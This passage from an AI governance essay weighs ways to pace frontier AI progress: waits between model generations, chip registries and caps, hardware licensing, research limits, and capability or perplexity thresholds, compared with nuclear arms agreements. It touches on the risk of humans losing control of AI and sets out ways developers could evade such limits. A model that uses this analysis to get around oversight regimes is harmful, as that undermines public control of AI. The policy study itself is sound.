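The time gained from a wait depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If it would have doubled the speed, researchers do 90 days of work during a 90-day wait instead of the equivalent of 180, and they can make up the difference in 45 days once the wait ends. A 14-day wait therefore delays the company by about a week. Häggström, a critic of Anthropic's plan, assumes that no progress happens during the wait and that six more generations of models remain before humans lose control. Under those assumptions, a 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days. If research continued at half speed during the waits, the gain would be 42 days.

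A wait that begins when training ends also lets the developer use earlier checkpoints. The developer could divide a large improvement into several small ones, none of them "significantly greater" than the last. TechTrenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. An agency with access to records of how staff used the model could check those decisions, but many projects would make a model both safer and more useful, such as teaching it to follow instructions more reliably.

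Deleting models would reduce the store directly. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on enforcing a pause, leans toward destroying at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models, which would also set back developers that distill them. But the chips and recipes would remain. If the example developer had to delete its year-2 model, it could train an equally good one in year 3 with about 0.85 × 10^27 FLOP, a fifth of that year's allowance. Inspectors would also find it very hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

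### Limiting the number of chips or their use

A chip registry would record the owner and location of each AI chip from manufacture to disposal. It would be fairly practical because few companies make the most advanced chips. *AI breakout time* notes that one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print these chips' finest patterns, about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each. The registry would also have to cover the millions of chips already sold, which nobody monitors well.

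Chips could help to confirm their own location. Aguirre describes a system in which a chip answers a message from a known station with a signature that only that chip can produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometers of the station. An inspector could use this to check where a chip was, but not what it was being used for.

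A registry alone would not reduce the stockpile. An ownership cap could stop it from growing faster than the training allowance. If the example developer's chip capacity grew 1.6-fold a year, as the allowance does, the allowance would stay at 20% of that capacity. After a sudden repeal in year 5, the developer could train with 4 times its allowance over a year, instead of 24.5 times without the ownership cap.

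By year 5, a cap on chips would leave the developer with only about 16% of the computing capacity it would otherwise have had, and many of the missing chips would have been used to serve customers. The cap would also have to count rented chips, since some leading developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their hardware. Even then, cloud companies could keep buying chips, and developers could bid for them when the cap ended.

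A yearly limit on chip production would affect cloud companies as well. Suppose the government wanted the world's stock of chips to grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. In the first year, chipmakers could add only 60% of the existing stock instead of 130%, so they would have to cut output by more than half. The limit would have to count computing power rather than the number of chips, because newer chips are faster. Everyone who used AI, including people with no connection to large training runs, would face higher prices or shortages.

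A limit on chip production would leave developers with fewer chips to stockpile and suddenly use when the limit ended. Factories would have to expand before the largest training runs became possible. But a country outside the agreement could keep producing chips, and the shortage would give it more reason to develop its own supply chain.

A government reserve could work more gradually. The government would buy some of each year's chips and release them in steps. At the prices used earlier, a million H100s would cost $25 billion and lose nearly $6 billion in value over the first year. If they sat idle, the government would also give up about $17.5 billion in rent. It could recover most of that rent by leasing the chips for inference only. The size of the reserve would then be known, but a government might use it for a very large training run in a war or a race with another country.

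Restricting what chips can do would burden customers less than restricting how many exist. Aguirre describes two methods using hardware security features. One lets a chip exchange data only with approved chips, which limits the size of a cluster. The other requires a new license after a set amount of training or inference. A limit on cluster size could prevent large training runs while leaving most customers unaffected, since inference can run on small groups of chips. Aguirre would require regular permission for fast-connected clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 1,000 H100s.

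Hardware limits would work best against a developer that tried to break the cap. If the government repealed the cap, it would probably unlock the chips too, and the stockpile would be as large as ever. While the limits were in force, small clusters could still test recipes and generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Whoever controlled the licenses could also shut down much of the economy's computing, and a hacker who stole the keys might too. Aguirre expects objections over privacy and surveillance, and warns that as chips improve, the rules would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually single chips.

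### Limiting research on better recipes

A regulator could limit the total compute that developers use for experiments. If exempt experiments could use no more compute in total than a developer's training allowance, the example developer could run about 1,000 experiments of 10^25 FLOP in year 5, instead of 31,000. This limit would mainly hinder automated research.

A limit on the compute used for experiments would do little to stop good ideas that can be tested with little compute. About half of the innovations in the 2025 study of compute requirements needed no more than 10^21 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilization can perform in a month. A rule strict enough to stop that work would have to cover single chips in universities and small companies. Inspectors would have to examine an enormous amount of ordinary computing, and much of the research they stopped would have nothing to do with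 frontier models.

A rule could instead limit how much AI speeds up research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* sets a threshold at AI that could triple the pace of a developer's software progress. A developer that saw warning signs would pause unless it had protective measures in place. At triple the pace, the recipes in the example would improve 27-fold a year instead of threefold. The rough calculation from METR's figures for Anthropic gave 34-fold, or 12-fold at the low end, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. We can't tell from this evidence whether Anthropic has already reached the threshold, so a regulator would have trouble enforcing it.

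Fist, Khan and colleagues also propose thresholds based on when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and toward work such as making further automation safer or helping people benefit from existing AI sooner.

But IFP is not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, particularly if governments regulated badly. Fist and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much such automation would speed up AI progress or how severe the risks would be. For now they recommend preparations that would cost little even if the danger never came, such as better government expertise and technology for verifying agreements. They think their approach to pacing would be impossible without these.

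They also want companies to share more about the science of AI progress, which would help a regulator estimate what unused training recipes companies have. But they oppose a legal duty to publish it and would reserve such duties for information about how companies manage risk. A regulator might therefore have to rely on voluntary disclosures, and a company would have little reason to reveal an improvement if doing so led to a lower compute limit.

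Even a complete ban on new research would not eliminate existing training recipes. An inspector can count chips and look for stored copies of models, but cannot verify that a company's staff do not know a recipe. A useful recipe may take only a few pages to describe, and researchers keep what they have learned when they change jobs. Deleting the code would slow them down, but they could write it again. Another group might also discover the same recipe independently.

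*AI breakout time* proposes banning research on training efficiency, but expects some people to continue illegally and publish their results. In one example, somebody leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The authority could respond by lowering the permitted capability level and destroying the model that now exceeds it. Aguirre would similarly let an agency lower the compute limit to offset better algorithms. Both approaches restrict the models or compute that could exploit new knowledge, but they work only if the authority learns about the improvement, so a secret recipe would escape them until somebody used it.

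### Limiting results instead of inputs

A limit on what models can do would apply to the results of a better training recipe as soon as a developer used it, and nobody would have to inspect the recipe. AI Futures Project also defines pacing by capability, as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree that training compute is a poor target because capability also comes from surrounding software and inference compute. But they would regulate large AI companies as a whole, which could cover internal models and research even when no single model had crossed a threshold.

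Diario TI reports that Amodei has also come to prefer capability thresholds to compute caps. According to NDTV Profit, he suggested in September that companies might evade limits on training compute, or on using AI to improve AI, more easily than tests of how models behave. An agency could block the training or use of a model that crossed a capability threshold unless safety had improved to match, but Amodei has not proposed specific levels.

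Compute could still help decide which companies the rules covered. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework that Anthropic published in June applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would review these criteria every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability.

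In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

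OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests, and focus the first one on whether people can monitor the models. Diario TI notes that their plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives the government no specific role.

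Perplexity is usually reported as a logarithm:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%.

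A limit on perplexity would catch pre-training recipes that a compute cap misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration. A developer can also measure perplexity during a training run and stop at the limit, whereas many tests of dangerous abilities work only on a model that already has them.

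Pachocki concedes four problems. The first is that developers use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief shares this concern, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average error per token. Testing every model on the same secret text and measuring the error per character would remove some of these differences, but a developer whose training data resembled the test would still have an advantage.

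Perplexity also does not measure performance on any task that people care about. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at each score, so a regulator could not tell from the number alone whether a model was dangerous. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers similarly object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

The third problem, that perplexity doesn't measure progress after pre-training, is the most serious for stored capability. Reasoning at length makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Zvi points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models improved enormously. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed most of that progress.

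The fourth problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose the excess above this floor falls with effective compute as in the earlier scaling-law example, with an exponent of 0.15. If the floor is 0.50, moving from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 8 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.60, it takes about 46 times as much. The same change in score could therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

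The three stores would fare differently under these rules:

| Limit | Withheld models | Spare chips | Unused recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Not limited | Not limited | Not limited |
| Tested capability | Limited if the tests apply before internal use | Not limited | Limited when a developer uses them |
| Perplexity | Limited in pre-training only | Not limited | Pre-training recipes limited when a developer uses them |

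Altman and Brockman's proposed limits on intelligence would resemble the last two rows, depending on how much those limits relied on perplexity and on other tests.

Limits on results could even lead to larger stores of unused chips and recipes than a growth cap would. If a developer waits at a capability threshold while its chips grow 2.3-fold a year and its recipes improve threefold, the effective compute available for its next run grows 6.9-fold a year, or about 48-fold in two years. Under the growth cap, if the developer uses its recipes promptly, the gap between its chips and its allowance widens only 1.44-fold a year. The regulator could space out the releases by setting the next threshold only slightly higher, as long as the threshold rule held. If the rule collapsed, the burst could be much larger than under the growth cap, so a government that limited results would still have reason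 to restrict chips.

### Two agreements on nuclear weapons

The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited the strategic nuclear warheads that the United States and Russia had ready to use, but not those they kept in storage. Each country agreed to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Neither had to destroy the warheads it removed, and the United States planned to keep some that it could deploy again. The treaty had no inspections of its own. It was due to expire on the day the limit took effect, although another treaty, New START, replaced it in 2011.

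A rule that counted only released models would have the same weakness. It could slow the public's access to AI while companies accumulated the strongest models internally. The Moscow Treaty still had some value because it reduced the number of warheads ready for immediate use, even though either country could have reversed the change. But an AI company could probably release a stored model faster than a government could put a large number of warheads back on missiles.

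The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers covered much more. Its limits on enriched uranium and centrifuges, the machines that enrich it, correspond roughly to the stores of AI capability:

| What Iran had | Main limit | Rough AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years | Finished models |
| Installed centrifuges | About 6,100, down from about 19,000, with 5,060 enriching uranium, for 10 years | Chips in use |
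| Centrifuges removed from service | Stored under international monitoring and used only as replacements | Spare chips |
| Research on better centrifuges | Small-scale tests of a few advanced designs | Recipes |

American officials used these limits to control breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated that during its first ten years the agreement would lengthen breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. That would give inspectors time to detect a violation and governments time to respond before Iran had the material.

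The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019. It installed more advanced centrifuges and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Britain, France and Germany warned that Iran's gains in knowledge were irreversible. After Israeli and American attacks damaged its enrichment plants in 2025, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said Iran could restart some enrichment within months because it still had the knowledge and industrial capacity.

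*AI breakout time* argues that the agreement failed for political reasons largely unrelated to its design. It proposes applying the same idea to AI by capping capabilities at a level from which a violator would need two to three years to reach a dangerous one. Because such estimates are so uncertain, this target is meant to leave at least one year in practice. The authority could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the cap or reducing the number of chips.

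In the example, suppose the dangerous level is 24.5 times the effective compute of the year-5 model. With 80% of its chips, the developer could reach it in about a year. If an ownership cap had limited the growth of its chips to 1.6-fold a year, the same run with the same recipe would take about six years. But recipes keep improving threefold a year, so the developer could do research for 21 months and then finish a more efficient run in 11, reaching the dangerous level after about two years and eight months. Better recipes would thus cancel more than half of the delay gained from the chip limit.

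Better technology also shortened Iran's breakout time, but enriched uranium did not help Iran invent better centrifuges. AI models can help researchers find better training recipes, so a developer closer to the dangerous level may also advance faster. Uranium is easier to control, too, because it can't be copied the way a model can. And Iran could leave centrifuges in storage without disrupting a service, whereas idling AI chips could take one away from millions of paying customers.

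Any breakout time calculated for AI would be much less certain than the one-year estimate for Iran, because inspectors there also knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to cause a catastrophe, and the answer may depend on the tools and inference compute available to it.
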